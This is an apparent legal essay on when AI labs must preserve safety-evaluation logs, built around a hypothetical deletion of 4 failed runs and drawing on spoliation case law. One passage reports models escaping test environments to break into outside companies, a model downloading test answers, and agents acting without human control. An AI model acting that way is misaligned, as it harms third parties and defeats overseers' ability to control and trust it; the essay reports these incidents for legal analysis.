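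Even a previous lawsuit over the same type of product may not oblige a company to keep its records for later ones. Ethicon, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary that made pelvic mesh implants, faced a suit over them in 2003, which the court dismissed in January 2004. Years later, plaintiffs in a much larger group of cases argued that the company should have kept its documents from 2003 onwards. As Mesh Medical Device News Desk's *J&J Mishandled Transvaginal Mesh Litigation Files* recounts, the judge saw nothing to suggest that Ethicon had "any reason in 2003 to anticipate additional litigation" over mesh. The preservation notice from the old suit was still in place, but employees knew the case was over.

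The Ethicon plaintiffs did better with documents lost later. According to the Southern District of West Virginia's *Pretrial Order # 100*, they claimed that the company had lost or destroyed tens of thousands of documents after its duty to keep them began. The judge agreed that Ethicon had failed to keep documents it should have. But according to the summary in Midpage's *In re Ethicon, Inc. Pelvic Repair Systems Product Liability Litigation*, she found the failure negligent rather than deliberate, and ordered the company to pay money instead of imposing the harsher sanctions the plaintiffs wanted.

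The litigation over Actos, a diabetes drug made by Takeda, went the other way. In 2002, after claims about liver injuries, Takeda told its employees to keep "any and all documents" relating to the drug. Gibbons Law Alert's *Takeda Part One* reports that the company renewed this litigation hold five times but deleted the files of 46 former employees. Nobody sued over bladder cancer until 2011, according to Owen's brief supporting the defence (*IADC amicus brief program*), but about 8,000 people had done so by the time of the brief. Takeda argued that the 2002 hold covered only liver injuries. The judge found no such limit in its wording and concluded that Takeda had owed the cancer patients a duty to keep records since 2002. She later told the jury that it could draw an adverse inference, according to Butler (2015).

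The Actos ruling depended more on the wording of Takeda's hold than on whether anyone could have foreseen cancer claims in 2002. It gives companies an unfortunate reason to write their holds narrowly, because a company that asks employees to keep everything may owe a duty to people it has never thought about. The ruling also predates the current Rule 37(e), and a judge today might hesitate to find that a company's instruction in one dispute created a duty to the plaintiffs in another.

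Taken with the Ethicon ruling, it suggests that a lab facing a steady series of suits, with a hold still in force, is in a much weaker position than one that fended off a single claim years ago. The similarity of the harm should matter too. The Abilify judge gave little weight to suits over different drugs for different conditions, but a second suit over a chatbot's replies to a suicidal user would closely resemble the first.

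### Record-keeping duties from other sources

A lab may have to keep evaluation records for reasons unrelated to any lawsuit. The Committee Note reprinted in the e-Discovery Team's *Rule 37(e)* mentions statutes, regulations, court orders in other cases and a party's own retention policies. Under the note, courts may consider these requirements but should remember that they often serve other purposes. A company that breaks one has not necessarily broken a duty to the person suing it or failed to take reasonable steps to preserve evidence for that person.

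The Abilify plaintiffs tried three times to rely on a duty to keep records that was owed to someone else, and failed each time. Drug companies must keep data on adverse events, including correspondence, for ten years, so the plaintiffs argued that the manufacturer should have kept relevant e-mails. The magistrate judge replied that the company owed this duty to the Food and Drug Administration, the US drug regulator, "and not the plaintiffs in this case", as Yeary quotes him. He said much the same about a subpoena from the Department of Justice, which was investigating how the company marketed the drug. He also held that the plaintiffs could not rely on a contract in which two manufacturers promised each other that they would keep safety data.

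Joseph nevertheless describes two ways an independent duty can help a plaintiff. One concerns foreseeability. If a rule requires a company to keep records to protect a particular group, and losing those records harms a member of that group, a court may conclude that the company should have expected that person to sue. The Abilify ruling suggests that judges will not always accept this argument, since patients are presumably among the people whom drug safety records protect. A user harmed by a chatbot would have a better chance with a statute that required labs to keep evaluation logs specifically for the benefit of users.

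A record-keeping rule can also help to prove intent. If a company knew about the rule and normally followed it, a court may infer that it broke the rule on purpose. Suppose that the lab in the example had a policy of keeping all evaluation logs for two years, and that the employee cut this to 30 days for the folder with the failures. The policy would not by itself create a duty to a future plaintiff, but the lab would need to explain the exception. A lab with no policy would have no exception to explain, so it would be better off in this respect than a lab that had one.

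### Whether labs should now expect these lawsuits

A suit over a user's death is now a real possibility for AI companies. In June 2026 a Canadian woman sued OpenAI in a California state court over her daughter's suicide. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* describes the case as part of "mounting litigation" alleging that the chatbot encourages or helps users to harm themselves. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers what appears to be the same case and reports that the mother blames the chatbot's design. On 16 October Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, announced three more suits against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Later that month the parents of a woman with epilepsy also sued. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports their allegation that ChatGPT designed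 a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive.

Claims like these make pre-release testing an obvious subject for discovery. A plaintiff alleging negligence will want to know which dangers the company found before release and what it did about them. A plaintiff challenging the design will want to know how the model behaved in tests and whether the company considered a safer version. The allegations remain unproven, and the October cases were only about seven weeks old at the start of December. But a lawsuit can be foreseeable whether or not it has merit, so the duty to preserve records depends more on the fact that people keep suing than on whether any of them has won.

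Several incidents in the summer of 2026 provide a different trigger for the duty to keep records, because the tests affected outsiders before anyone could sue over a released product. Robinson (2026), who publishes a journal on electronic evidence, describes how OpenAI's models exploited an unknown software flaw during a cybersecurity test, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which its models had reached outside systems, because a configuration error had left the test machines online. Meta confirmed that a similar error had let one of its models exploit a weakness at another company. In a fourth, less serious case, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI downloaded the answers to a test through a connection that the testers had left open.

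When an AI model breaks into a company's systems, that company is an identifiable potential claimant, and the lab may know about the intrusion before the company does. Robinson reports that neither of the two organisations Anthropic contacted had noticed the intrusion. Because the test of foreseeability is objective, a lab that discovers such an incident probably has to keep the relevant logs at once, even if no lawyer has written to it. Robinson, more cautiously, says only that agent and evaluation logs "may become subject" to preservation duties once a party reasonably anticipates litigation.

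Contractors may hold some of these logs. Irregular, a security-testing company, ran the test environments in the Anthropic and Meta incidents. Joseph explains that a party with a contractual right to obtain evidence from someone else has enough control over it to face sanctions for failing to preserve it. A lab with such a right would also need to tell its contractor to stop deleting logs.

The broadest case came on 12 November 2026, when Public Citizen and three other nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, filed by Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs, lists several incidents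 in which AI agents acted without human control. One agent allegedly tried to hack a university's digital library, and another sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups allege that the companies know of no reliable way to control their systems. On 13 November, Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reported that no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

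The five companies presumably already have to keep evidence relevant to this suit, under California law while it remains in a state court. Because the plaintiffs object to the development of advanced AI in general, a company could not easily exclude the evaluations of its next model just because nobody has used it yet. The plaintiffs also quote the companies' own warnings, such as Anthropic's statement to potential investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Such warnings make it harder for a company to say it did not expect serious harm, though they do not identify a particular claim or claimant.

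### One model, one harm

Labs can reasonably reply that a suit about one model's conversations with one user does not make every log of every later model relevant. If it did, a company that had ever been sued would have to keep everything, a result the Abilify magistrate judge rejected. The drafters of Rule 37(e) also thought that an early warning of litigation may give little indication of which information will matter, and that judges should not let hindsight make the answer look obvious.

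A second Abilify ruling, *In re Abilify (Aripiprazole) Products Liability Litigation* (Northern District of Florida, 2018), supports the reply fairly directly. The plaintiffs requested limited discovery about Rexulti, another antipsychotic developed by the same manufacturer, which the parties agreed was widely considered Abilify's successor. The plaintiffs argued that the two drugs worked in a similar way and that the company had hidden Abilify's risks to protect Rexulti's sales. The judge refused the request because they had no scientific evidence that Rexulti caused compulsive behaviour and she considered their theory about the company's motive speculative. She wrote that the case concerned "a single drug", and a lab could similarly argue that a case against it concerned a single model.

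But the comparison is imperfect. The company had already produced tens of thousands of documents about its decisions on Abilify's safety and labelling, and the judge was deciding what else it had to hand over. A company has to decide what to keep much earlier, when it knows less about what will be relevant. Successive AI models may also be easier to compare than successive drugs, because a lab can give each model the same test messages. The family of someone who died after using an older chatbot might well want the results for its replacement, because much better results would be some evidence that the lab could have made the older one safer.

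The reply works better when the harms differ. A lab facing suits over suicides has little reason to think the plaintiffs will need its logs from a test of chemistry knowledge. It has much more reason to keep logs from a test of how a model responds to suicidal users, whichever model it was testing. A large company should also be able to afford to keep that smaller set. Anthropic, for example, evidently still had usable records of more than 141,000 runs when it wanted to investigate them.

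### The 20 runs on different dates

Suppose that the lab deletes the 4 logs three weeks before release, when nobody has yet sued any AI company over a suicide. The lab probably has no duty to keep them. It knows that its model sometimes answers suicidal users badly, but the public has not used it yet, and a court following the Abilify ruling would regard a future lawsuit as only a possibility. The plaintiff could reply that a 20 percent failure rate on such a dangerous subject made a lawsuit likely once many people used the model. This argument is reasonable, but to accept it the court would have to hold that a bad test result is enough on its own to trigger the duty.

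If other AI companies have faced such suits but this lab has not, it is less clear whether the lab must keep its records. The Abilify ruling still helps the lab, because the earlier suits in that case were about other drugs. But those drugs treated different conditions, whereas general-purpose chatbots have similar conversations with similar users, so a reasonable lab might well expect to be sued too.

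The plaintiff's argument is much stronger if the deletion happens in December 2026 and several families are already suing this lab over suicides linked to its older models. The lab then knows what harm people complain of and what kind of person sues, and it has just tested for that same harm. It could still argue that it built the new model to behave better and had no reason to expect a claim about it. A judge might accept this if the earlier suits had ended, as in the Ethicon case. While the suits are pending, the argument looks weak, particularly for the failed runs.

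The plaintiff would have a harder time if the lab's only pending case were the one that Public Citizen and the others brought in November. That suit is mainly about cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, so the logs of a test on suicidal users have little obvious connection to it. Even if the logs were relevant, the lab might argue that it owed the duty to preserve them only to the nonprofit groups, and not to a user it had never heard of. The Abilify manufacturer made a similar argument about the government's subpoena. In practice, the user might still benefit if the lab's lawyers responded to the suit with a hold as broad as Takeda's.

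A lab takes a greater risk the longer it waits after release to delete its logs, so a lab that wants to get rid of them has an incentive to do it early. Suppose that a user is harmed eight months after release and a lawyer writes to the lab two months later. If the lab deletes the logs after receiving the letter, it has clearly failed to keep evidence for a foreseeable lawsuit. If it deletes them between the harm and the letter, much depends on whether it had heard about the user, perhaps from a news report or a complaint to its support staff. If it deletes them before the harm, the plaintiff must again rely on earlier suits and on what the tests revealed.

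The lab's motive can weaken this advantage. The Federal Circuit treated Rambus's retention policy as evidence that litigation was foreseeable, because the company had adopted the policy as part of its plans for litigation. If the plaintiff finds a message from the employee saying that the 4 logs would look terrible in court, the lab will struggle to argue that no reasonable company would have expected litigation. The message would not settle the question, because one employee may worry more than is reasonable, but it would help prove both the duty to preserve the logs and the intent to deprive. Without such evidence, an early deletion may well look routine.

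## Proving that a deletion was meant to deprive an opponent of evidence

To get the adverse inference, a plaintiff must prove both that the lab had to keep its logs and that it deleted them with the intent to deprive an opponent of evidence. Most of the evidence about why the logs disappeared will be in the lab's own systems and its staff's memories.

### A deliberate deletion is not enough

Judges consider why a party deleted information as well as whether it did so on purpose. In *Ayers v. Heritage-Crystal Clean*, which Allman cites, the judge believed that a party had deleted electronic information intentionally, but not to keep it from the other side.

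The Second Circuit, which decided *Residential Funding*, now applies the same test. In *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025), a man sued Yonkers police officers over his arrest and testified that they had tased him twice. Each use of the taser was supposed to produce a video, but an officer said that the first one "had somehow been overwritten". The man's girlfriend testified that she saw another officer at the station with a USB drive and heard her say that it showed "everything that we did and nothing that he did". The trial judge doubted that the first video had ever existed, partly because the taser's log recorded only one use during the arrest. He also thought that officers hiding a second use were unlikely to have testified about it openly. The appeals court upheld his refusal to give an adverse inference instruction, holding that losing electronic evidence negligently, or even knowingly, does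 not meet the standard.

The ruling cleared up some confusion, because Second Circuit judges were still referring to the old negligence standard in electronic cases as late as 2023. That standard now applies only to paper and physical evidence. The court listed the Fourth, Fifth, Sixth, Eighth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits as agreeing with it, and later decisions have not departed from that position. Mealey's reported in *11th Circuit* (2025) that an Eleventh Circuit panel in July 2025 upheld a refusal to enter a default judgment over missing police video because the plaintiffs had not shown bad faith. In a 2026 case about deleted prison video, the Eastern District of Michigan cited a 2025 Sixth Circuit decision and said that sanctions are available only under the rule's two branches.

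Most of the large US labs are based in California, which belongs to the Ninth Circuit. *Gregory v. State of Montana* (Judge Collins, 2024) shows how much carelessness that court will tolerate before it allows the inference. A woman accused a probation officer of injuring her in a car park, where a surveillance camera filmed the encounter. Four days later her lawyer asked an official for the footage. The official assumed that the system kept recordings for 30 days, but it kept them for 17. He tried to burn a CD, but the burner's power cord was missing, so he filmed the screen with his phone. He bought a new cord, but the files were too large for a CD. By the time he tried a flash drive, the system had erased the footage.

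The trial judge called this reckless and told the jury to treat the officer's use of excessive force as established. The jury awarded $75,000. The Ninth Circuit overturned the verdict and ordered a new trial, because recklessness is not intent to deprive. It also held that a judge cannot avoid the intent requirement by relying on a court's general power to punish misconduct.

The motive must also concern the lawsuit. A lab employee might delete failed runs to get a model through an internal review, or to keep an embarrassing result out of the published report. Either would be dishonest, but neither is plainly an attempt to keep evidence from an opponent in court. A judge might infer such an attempt anyway, particularly if the lab was already facing similar suits. The lab could respond by admitting that it wanted to mislead the public instead, but that admission could hurt its case with a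 jury.

### How courts infer a motive

People who destroy evidence rarely record their intent, so judges infer it from the circumstances. Judge Hurwitz (2024), in *Alyssa Jones v. Riot Hospitality Group LLC*, lists the timing of the destruction, active steps to delete evidence, and selective preservation. Allman adds the party's record-keeping policies and the lack of a credible explanation.

Jones, a former waitress, sued the owner of a bar in Arizona. The bar's lawyers noticed that she seemed to have abruptly stopped texting people she had been messaging almost daily. A spreadsheet from the company that had copied her phone showed that messages to her co-workers had been deleted. After a judge later ordered her and several witnesses to hand over their phones, she and one witness got new ones. A forensic specialist compared the number of messages on each pair of phones and concluded that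 there had been an organised effort to delete evidence. Jones could not explain why she had deleted some messages and kept others from around the same time. The trial judge dismissed her case, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal.

A court can also find this intent when a company does nothing to preserve evidence. In *Skanska USA Civil Southeast Inc. v. Bagelheads, Inc.* (Judge Grant, 2023), a hurricane tore 28 of a construction company's barges loose in a Florida bay, and they damaged a bridge. Skanska issued a litigation hold about a month later, but for at least seven months it made no effort to collect data from the phones of the employees involved. It lost the data from five of 13 phones. It had wiped two under its normal procedure for departing staff, and an employee had allegedly dropped another overboard. Before checking whether the phone data still existed, Skanska also told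 the court that nobody had deleted any documents about its storm preparations.

The trial judge found no convincing explanation except bad faith and drew two adverse inferences against Skanska. On appeal, the company argued that it had not actively destroyed anything. The Eleventh Circuit answered that a failure to act can be enough, and that following an ordinary deletion policy "is not a silver bullet". But the appeal judges admitted that the question would have been close if they had been deciding it afresh, since Skanska might have been only grossly negligent. In *Alabama Aircraft v. Boeing*, which Allman also discusses, a trial judge in the same circuit likewise inferred intent from what he considered blatantly irresponsible behaviour.

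Courts do not always find intent when a party fails to explain a deletion. In *Government Employees Health Association v. Actelion Pharmaceuticals Ltd* (District of Maryland, 2023), a drug company was accused of blocking cheaper versions of its medicine. Johnson & Johnson had bought the company and was moving its data to a new system. About nine months after the lawsuit arrived, Johnson & Johnson sent an in-house lawyer a list of former employees whose files it planned to delete. According to Johnson & Johnson, he approved the list, which included a former president of the company, but in his deposition he refused to confirm this, citing attorney-client privilege, the right to withhold confidential legal communications.

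The judge decided that the lawyer had probably checked the names against his own litigation hold from the previous year, which had wrongly left out the same people. The judge thought it "just as likely" that the lawyer had approved the deletion through inattention. The company had produced about 1.6 million pages from other employees and central files. Its outside lawyers had also named four of the five former employees as people likely to have relevant documents, apparently without knowing that their files were gone. Someone who had deliberately destroyed those files would probably not have wanted to draw attention to them.

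Jones argued that she could not have meant to hide anything because she had produced thousands of messages, but the Ninth Circuit answered that producing some evidence does not excuse destroying the rest. In the Actelion case, by contrast, the large volume of surviving documents helped the company considerably. The courts probably differed because Jones had picked out individual messages to delete from a collection she otherwise kept, whereas Actelion lost whole mailboxes, including both helpful and harmful contents. A lab that loses 4 failed runs and keeps 16 passes from the same test looks more like Jones.

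### Whose intent counts in a company

A lab can act only through its staff, and the employee who shortened the retention period may have told nobody. In *GN Netcom, Inc. v. Plantronics, Inc.* (D. Del. 2016), an executive disobeyed his employer's instructions to preserve evidence. Don Houston ran the sales department of Plantronics, a headset maker, and sat on its 12-person executive committee. When a competitor threatened to sue over its sales practices, Plantronics issued a litigation hold, trained its staff and sent reminders every quarter. Houston still told colleagues to delete e-mails about competition. Over three months, he also deleted more than 40 percent of his own e-mails and then removed them from his deleted items folder.

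Plantronics argued that it should not be held responsible for Houston's conduct, but the judge disagreed. Orrick's *Court Awards $3M Sanction and Adverse Inference for Spoliation in Antitrust Case* (2016) considers the case noteworthy partly because the judge attributed that conduct to the company despite its precautions. The company's behaviour after it found out also counted against it. Its forensic consultants said they needed another $2,000 to $5,000 to finish measuring the loss, but Plantronics did not have them complete the work. Its chief executive then testified that he believed the company had recovered all the deleted e-mails.

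According to Justia's *GN Netcom Inc v Plantronics Inc* (2019), the judge found an intent to deprive the competitor of evidence, fined Plantronics $3 million and ordered it to pay the competitor's costs of pursuing the issue, but refused to enter a default judgment. Under the jury instructions in *GN Netcom Inc. v. Plantronics Inc* (2017), jurors were "permitted – but not required" to infer that the lost e-mails would have helped the competitor or harmed Plantronics. Allman reports that the judge in a case over Google's app store also preferred a permissive instruction to ending the case because of lost chat messages.

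Other judges have been more willing to distinguish a company's conduct from its employee's. In *Wisk Aero LLC v. Archer Aviation Inc* (2023), a Northern District of California case between two aircraft companies, the judge called an Archer employee's conduct wrongful but refused to sanction Archer. He was not sure that the employee had meant to keep evidence from Wisk. Archer had disclosed the conduct after discovering it, and he saw no evidence that it had known earlier.

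These cases suggest that courts would judge a lab largely on the seniority of whoever deleted the records and on how the lab responded. If a junior engineer deleted the logs against instructions, and the lab promptly told the plaintiff and searched its backups, the lab could rely on the Archer decision. But if the people who wrote "16 of 16" in the published report knew that there had been 20 runs, the lab could not easily say that the engineer had acted alone.

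Defendants can benefit when nobody can identify who deleted the evidence, as happened in the Northern District of California's *Dish Network LLC v Jadoo TV Inc* (2023). The court found the defendants negligent, perhaps grossly so, in losing a man's e-mails, but the plaintiff had not shown that any individual deleted them intentionally. Allman describes two cases in which judges were stricter. In *Decker v. Target*, the court found that the retailer had intended to deprive its opponent of records, because it had not properly instructed the employees who failed to keep them. In *Moody v. CSX Transportation*, the judge inferred intent from the "stunningly derelict" failures of several employees. Both decisions seem hard to reconcile with the Ninth Circuit's later ruling on the Montana footage, which found that a series of failures by officials was only reckless. A lab in California could reasonably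 argue that poor supervision alone is not intent.

### Who decides, and how certain they must be

Most judges decide for themselves whether a party intended to deprive its opponent of evidence. The Second Circuit held in the Yonkers case that judges may do this or leave the question to the jury. If the jury decides, the judge should tell the jurors that they may draw the adverse inference only if they first find intent. The Eleventh Circuit approved an instruction of this kind in the Boeing case. The Fifth Circuit went further in a case about physical evidence, holding that a jury should decide whether there was bad faith if the parties genuinely dispute the facts.

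A judge might prefer to let a jury decide intent when the question is close or overlaps with the main dispute. The lawsuit over the chatbot is a good candidate, because what the lab's staff knew about the failures bears both on why they deleted the logs and on whether they were negligent to release the model. Sending the question to the jury would usually help the plaintiff, because jurors would hear the whole story of the deletion and could be influenced by it even if they did not find intent. For the same reason, some judges keep the matter from the jury. Allman cites a ruling in *Waymo v. Uber* that evidence about spoliation should not take over the trial and distract from the merits.

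Courts also disagree about how strong the proof must be. The Second Circuit requires a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that intent must be more likely than not. It reasoned that this is the normal standard in civil cases, that the rule's drafters could have written in a stricter one, and that intent is already hard enough to prove. The judge in Actelion thought the Fourth Circuit appeared to require "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard, for harsh sanctions. He added that the plaintiff would have failed under either standard.

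Whichever standard applies, the first decision is hard to overturn, because appeal judges accept a trial judge's findings of fact unless those findings are clearly wrong. Skanska lost its appeal for this reason, although the appeal judges considered the evidence finely balanced. The same rule protected the trial judge's decision in Yonkers, although his ruling did not discuss the girlfriend's testimony. Two judges could therefore reach opposite conclusions about a lab's motive from the same 4 missing logs, and both could be upheld.

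### What the pattern of the missing logs proves

The plaintiff's most striking evidence would be that a random fault deleting 4 of the 20 logs had only a 1 in 4,845 chance of deleting exactly the 4 failures. There are (20 × 19 × 18 × 17) ÷ (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 4,845 ways to choose 4 logs out of 20, and only one includes all 4 failures. A court could therefore comfortably reject a random fault as the explanation.

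But the calculation assumes that the fault was equally likely to delete any 4 logs. In the example, the storage system deleted a whole folder, which held only the failures. Suppose the lab's software automatically files passes in one folder and failures in another. An employee who shortened the retention period for one folder without looking inside would have had a 1 in 2 chance of deleting the failures. The 1 in 4,845 figure would then not be evidence of the employee's intent, and the plaintiff would have to explain why the employee chose that folder.

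Nor is 1 in 4,845 the probability that the lab is innocent. Suppose that, before learning which logs are missing, a judge considers three explanations equally likely:

- A fault deleted 4 logs at random.
- An engineer cleared out the failed runs for some harmless reason.
- An employee deleted the failed runs to hide them from future plaintiffs.

A random fault would almost never leave exactly the 16 passes, while a harmless clear-out or an attempt to hide the failures always would. Once the judge learns that only the failures are missing, the probability of a random fault falls to about 1 in 9,700, and the other two explanations rise to just under 50 percent each. The plaintiff has shown that somebody or something selected the failures for deletion, but not that hiding them was a more likely reason than a harmless clear-out. The plaintiff in the Actelion case ended in a similar position.

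If a judge starts out thinking that hiding the transcripts and the innocent explanation are equally likely, one more piece of evidence could decide the matter. The system's records might show that the employee opened all 4 transcripts minutes before changing the setting. If the judge thinks this is four times as likely under the first explanation as under the second, the probability of hiding rises to about 80 percent. That would satisfy the Second Circuit's standard, but perhaps not a judge who wanted clear and convincing evidence. Judges do not put numbers on their doubts like this, and the equal starting chances are invented, but the example shows why the plaintiff needs evidence that fits one explanation better than the other.

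### Testing the lab's explanation

Before arguing about motive, the plaintiff has to establish that there were 20 runs. The Yonkers plaintiff failed partly because the judge was not sure that the missing video had existed. An evaluation system that numbers its runs would help, since a jump from 6 to 8 would suggest that a run is missing. Bills for computing time might also show 20 runs. Where no such list exists, experts can sometimes estimate the loss. The consultants in the Plantronics case compared the e-mails they had collected from Houston with those on later backup tapes, and calculated that between 36,397 and 90,574 could not be recovered.

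The lab would then have to explain why only the failures disappeared. It might blame the harness, the software that sends the test messages and records the replies. If the harness had cut off 4 replies halfway, the grader could have marked the fragments as failures. Engineers often inspect failures more closely than passes, so they might find and discard these runs without wanting to hide anything. But they would normally fix the fault and repeat the runs, leaving a bug report, a code change and some later run numbers. A surviving note from the grader would be even better evidence, because it could show whether the reason for the failure was "reply cut off" or "model encouraged the user".

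The lab may also have deleted the failures because their settings were out of date. It may have seen 4 early failures, changed the model's standing instructions, and then recorded 16 passes. The run numbers and saved configurations would show whether the failures came first and used different instructions. If the passes and failures alternate under identical settings, this explanation is false. If it is true, the old logs would show that the lab found a danger and responded, which might have helped its defence. But they would also show that the lab knew of the danger, so it could have had reasons both to keep them and to delete them.

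The failed replies might have described methods of suicide, and a lab could reasonably want to limit who can read them. But it could do that by restricting access to the folder, and a plaintiff would ask what the lab does with dangerous replies from other tests. If the lab keeps instructions for making weapons in a restricted archive, it would struggle to explain why it had to delete these 4 conversations.

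Privacy would be a better reason for the deletion if the testers had adapted their messages from real users' conversations. But the lab kept the 16 passes, which presumably used similar messages. If its privacy team ordered the deletion, the lab should also be able to produce the order.

Saving storage costs is a poor explanation for deleting 4 text transcripts, which take up almost no space. That explanation is more plausible if the folder held failed runs from hundreds of tests, each with a large amount of technical data attached. The plaintiff should find out how large the folder was and which other settings the employee changed that day. An employee who shortened the retention period for 30 large folders was probably saving space, but that motive is unlikely if the employee changed only one small folder, a day after a colleague called the failures a problem for the release.

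Some of these traces may be gone too, because systems often keep access records for a limited time and a lawsuit that begins 14 months after release may start after they have been erased. Forensic analysis also has limits. In another case in the District of Delaware, an expert reported that no analysis could confirm when someone had deleted a message or how many were missing.

The remaining evidence is testimony from staff, who may remember little or have reasons to protect themselves. Houston testified three times before a hearing on his deletions. At first he could not recall deleting any e-mails himself. He later said he did not believe he had deleted any about competition, and finally that he had fully complied with the litigation hold as far as he knew. He explained that he had disliked the tone of the e-mails and thought the company's technical staff kept copies of everything. The judge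 still found an intent to deprive, but the plaintiff had Houston's written instructions to delete, and an engineer who quietly changed a setting might leave no comparable evidence.

### What a plaintiff can get without proving intent

A plaintiff who cannot prove intent can still ask for curative measures under Rule 37(e)(1) if the loss has harmed the case. Judges vary widely in what they allow. In *EPAC Technologies v. HarperCollins Christian Publishing*, which Allman describes, the judge told jurors that a party had negligently failed to keep data that "may have shown" relevant facts, and that they could give this whatever weight they thought appropriate. The Sixth Circuit approved the instruction. An equivalent instruction in the chatbot case would tell jurors that the lab had failed to keep 4 logs that may have shown how the model answered suicidal users.

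The Actelion judge was much more cautious. He drafted an instruction telling jurors that the company had failed to keep information it had a duty to keep, but that they "should not speculate" about what it contained or which side it would have helped. They were also told not to assume that the plaintiff had failed to prove its case merely because the documents were missing. This stops the plaintiff from losing because the company destroyed evidence, but it gives jurors little reason to think badly of the company.

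Allman prefers the judge's approach in *Hollis v. CEVA Logistics*, a dispute about whether a company had fired a worker because of his race. Jurors could consider the loss of a video along with the other evidence. But they could presume that the video was unfavourable to the company only if they found that the company had failed to keep it so that the worker couldn't use it. The case settled before the jurors began deliberating.

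Courts also differ on what lawyers may say about the loss. In one of Allman's cases, the court let a party argue that the missing information was unfavourable to the opponent who lost it. In another, a judge excluded an argument because it was too close to an adverse inference instruction. Winston & Strawn's *Significant Sanctions Ruling by the Ninth Circuit Rejects Inherent Authority* (2024) notes that judges had been using instructions about lost evidence more broadly as curative measures, and interprets the Montana decision as a warning against some of them. In that decision, the Ninth Circuit held that a measure with the same effect as an adverse inference requires the same finding of intent, and gave the example of barring a party from offering any evidence on the central issue in a case.

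So a judge could probably still bar the lab's claim of "16 of 16", but barring all evidence that the model was safe would almost certainly go too far. The Actelion judge refused to strike even three of the company's 33 defences, because they were among the main justifications for its conduct.

Jurors who hear about the loss may draw the inference on their own, even if the judge tells them not to speculate. A formal instruction to draw it still helps the plaintiff, because it comes "dressed in the authority of the court", as one appeal court put it, and so carries more weight than the same argument from a lawyer. The formal inference can also help fill gaps in the plaintiff's proof, which matters if there is little other evidence of the model's outputs.

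How much the plaintiff needs that help depends on what has survived. If a spreadsheet still records 16 passes and 4 failures, the jury can learn of the failures directly, and only the content of the replies is missing. If the spreadsheet is also gone, the plaintiff may never learn that there were any failures.

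## What the deletion disputes involving OpenAI show about proof

Several opponents have accused OpenAI of destroying evidence, in lawsuits over training data, chat logs and hardware designs. None of these disputes is known to concern safety evaluations, but they show what happens when a plaintiff asks a large AI lab why it deleted something. A plaintiff looking for the 4 missing logs would probably meet some of the same obstacles.

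### Two deleted datasets

The best-documented dispute is about pirated books. According to Judge Stein's *Opinion & Order* (2026), an OpenAI employee downloaded them in 2018 from Library Genesis, a website of copied books. OpenAI turned them into two datasets, Books1 and Books2, which it used to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It stopped using the datasets in late 2021 and deleted them in mid-2022. Authors began suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023.

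In March 2024 OpenAI's outside lawyers wrote to the authors that the company had deleted the datasets "due to their non-use", and in April they told the court the same. But in January 2025 Michael Trinh, one of OpenAI's in-house lawyers, testified that legal counsel had been involved in the decision. OpenAI's lawyer then told him not to answer any more questions about it, citing attorney-client privilege.

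The authors argued that non-use was not a privileged reason, or that OpenAI had lost any privilege by disclosing it. Magistrate Judge Wang, who handles pre-trial disputes in the case, ordered another deposition. On 10 June 2025 the authors asked for testimony on "all reasons" for the deletion. Three days later, OpenAI withdrew its two letters and replaced them with versions that did not mention non-use. It also said it would not put forward any non-privileged reason in the lawsuit. When Trinh testified again in July, he identified people who had taken part in the decision and said when they had made it. He refused, on instructions from OpenAI's outside lawyers, to give even the non-privileged facts about the reasons.

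On 24 November 2025 Judge Wang ruled that OpenAI had waived its privilege, and so had lost the right to keep the relevant communications from 2022 confidential. She thought OpenAI had disclosed one of its supposedly privileged reasons, made a "moving target" of its position, and put its good faith in dispute by denying that it had wilfully infringed the copyrights.

OpenAI took the matter to Judge Stein, the district judge in charge of the case. A district judge can set aside a magistrate judge's order of this kind only if it is clearly wrong or contrary to law. On 6 February 2026 he rejected all three of her grounds and set the order aside.

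### Why the legal advice stayed private

Stein held that the words "due to non-use" do not reveal anything a lawyer said, so OpenAI had disclosed nothing privileged. He also thought OpenAI's position had been fairly consistent, because it had always claimed privilege over its communications with lawyers. He called OpenAI's later statement that there were "no non-privileged reasons" for the deletion inartful, but did not think it justified finding a waiver of privilege.

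The ruling on wilfulness matters more for other companies. A party cannot rely on legal advice in its case and then withhold that advice from its opponent. It can also lose the privilege by claiming that it honestly believed its conduct was lawful, since its lawyers may have told it otherwise. But OpenAI had only denied the authors' allegation of wilfulness. The authors have to prove that allegation, and a defendant can deny it without revealing what its lawyers advised.

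A court can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, but it can limit damages to $200 per work if the infringer proves that it acted in good faith. For 1,000 books, damages could therefore be as high as $150 million or as low as $200,000. They could also fall between those figures if the authors fail to prove wilfulness and OpenAI fails to prove good faith.

OpenAI gave up the good-faith defence to keep its legal advice privileged. Its lawyers told the court in January 2026 that they would rely on other arguments, such as fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. OpenAI can still present facts that count against wilfulness, but it cannot have employees testify that they thought their conduct was legal. OpenAI may lose little by this if it expects to win on fair use, or if disclosing the advice would have been embarrassing.

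The authors also relied on the crime-fraud exception, under which the privilege does not protect communications that further a crime or fraud. They had to show probable cause to believe that the advice about the deletion furthered a crime and was meant to help commit or conceal it. Judge Wang read a sample of the documents in private and found that the exception did not apply, because the alleged crime was downloading the books and any discussion of deleting the datasets must have come later. Stein agreed that the authors had not shown that the advice was meant to conceal criminal infringement, especially as OpenAI had since given them recovered copies of the datasets.

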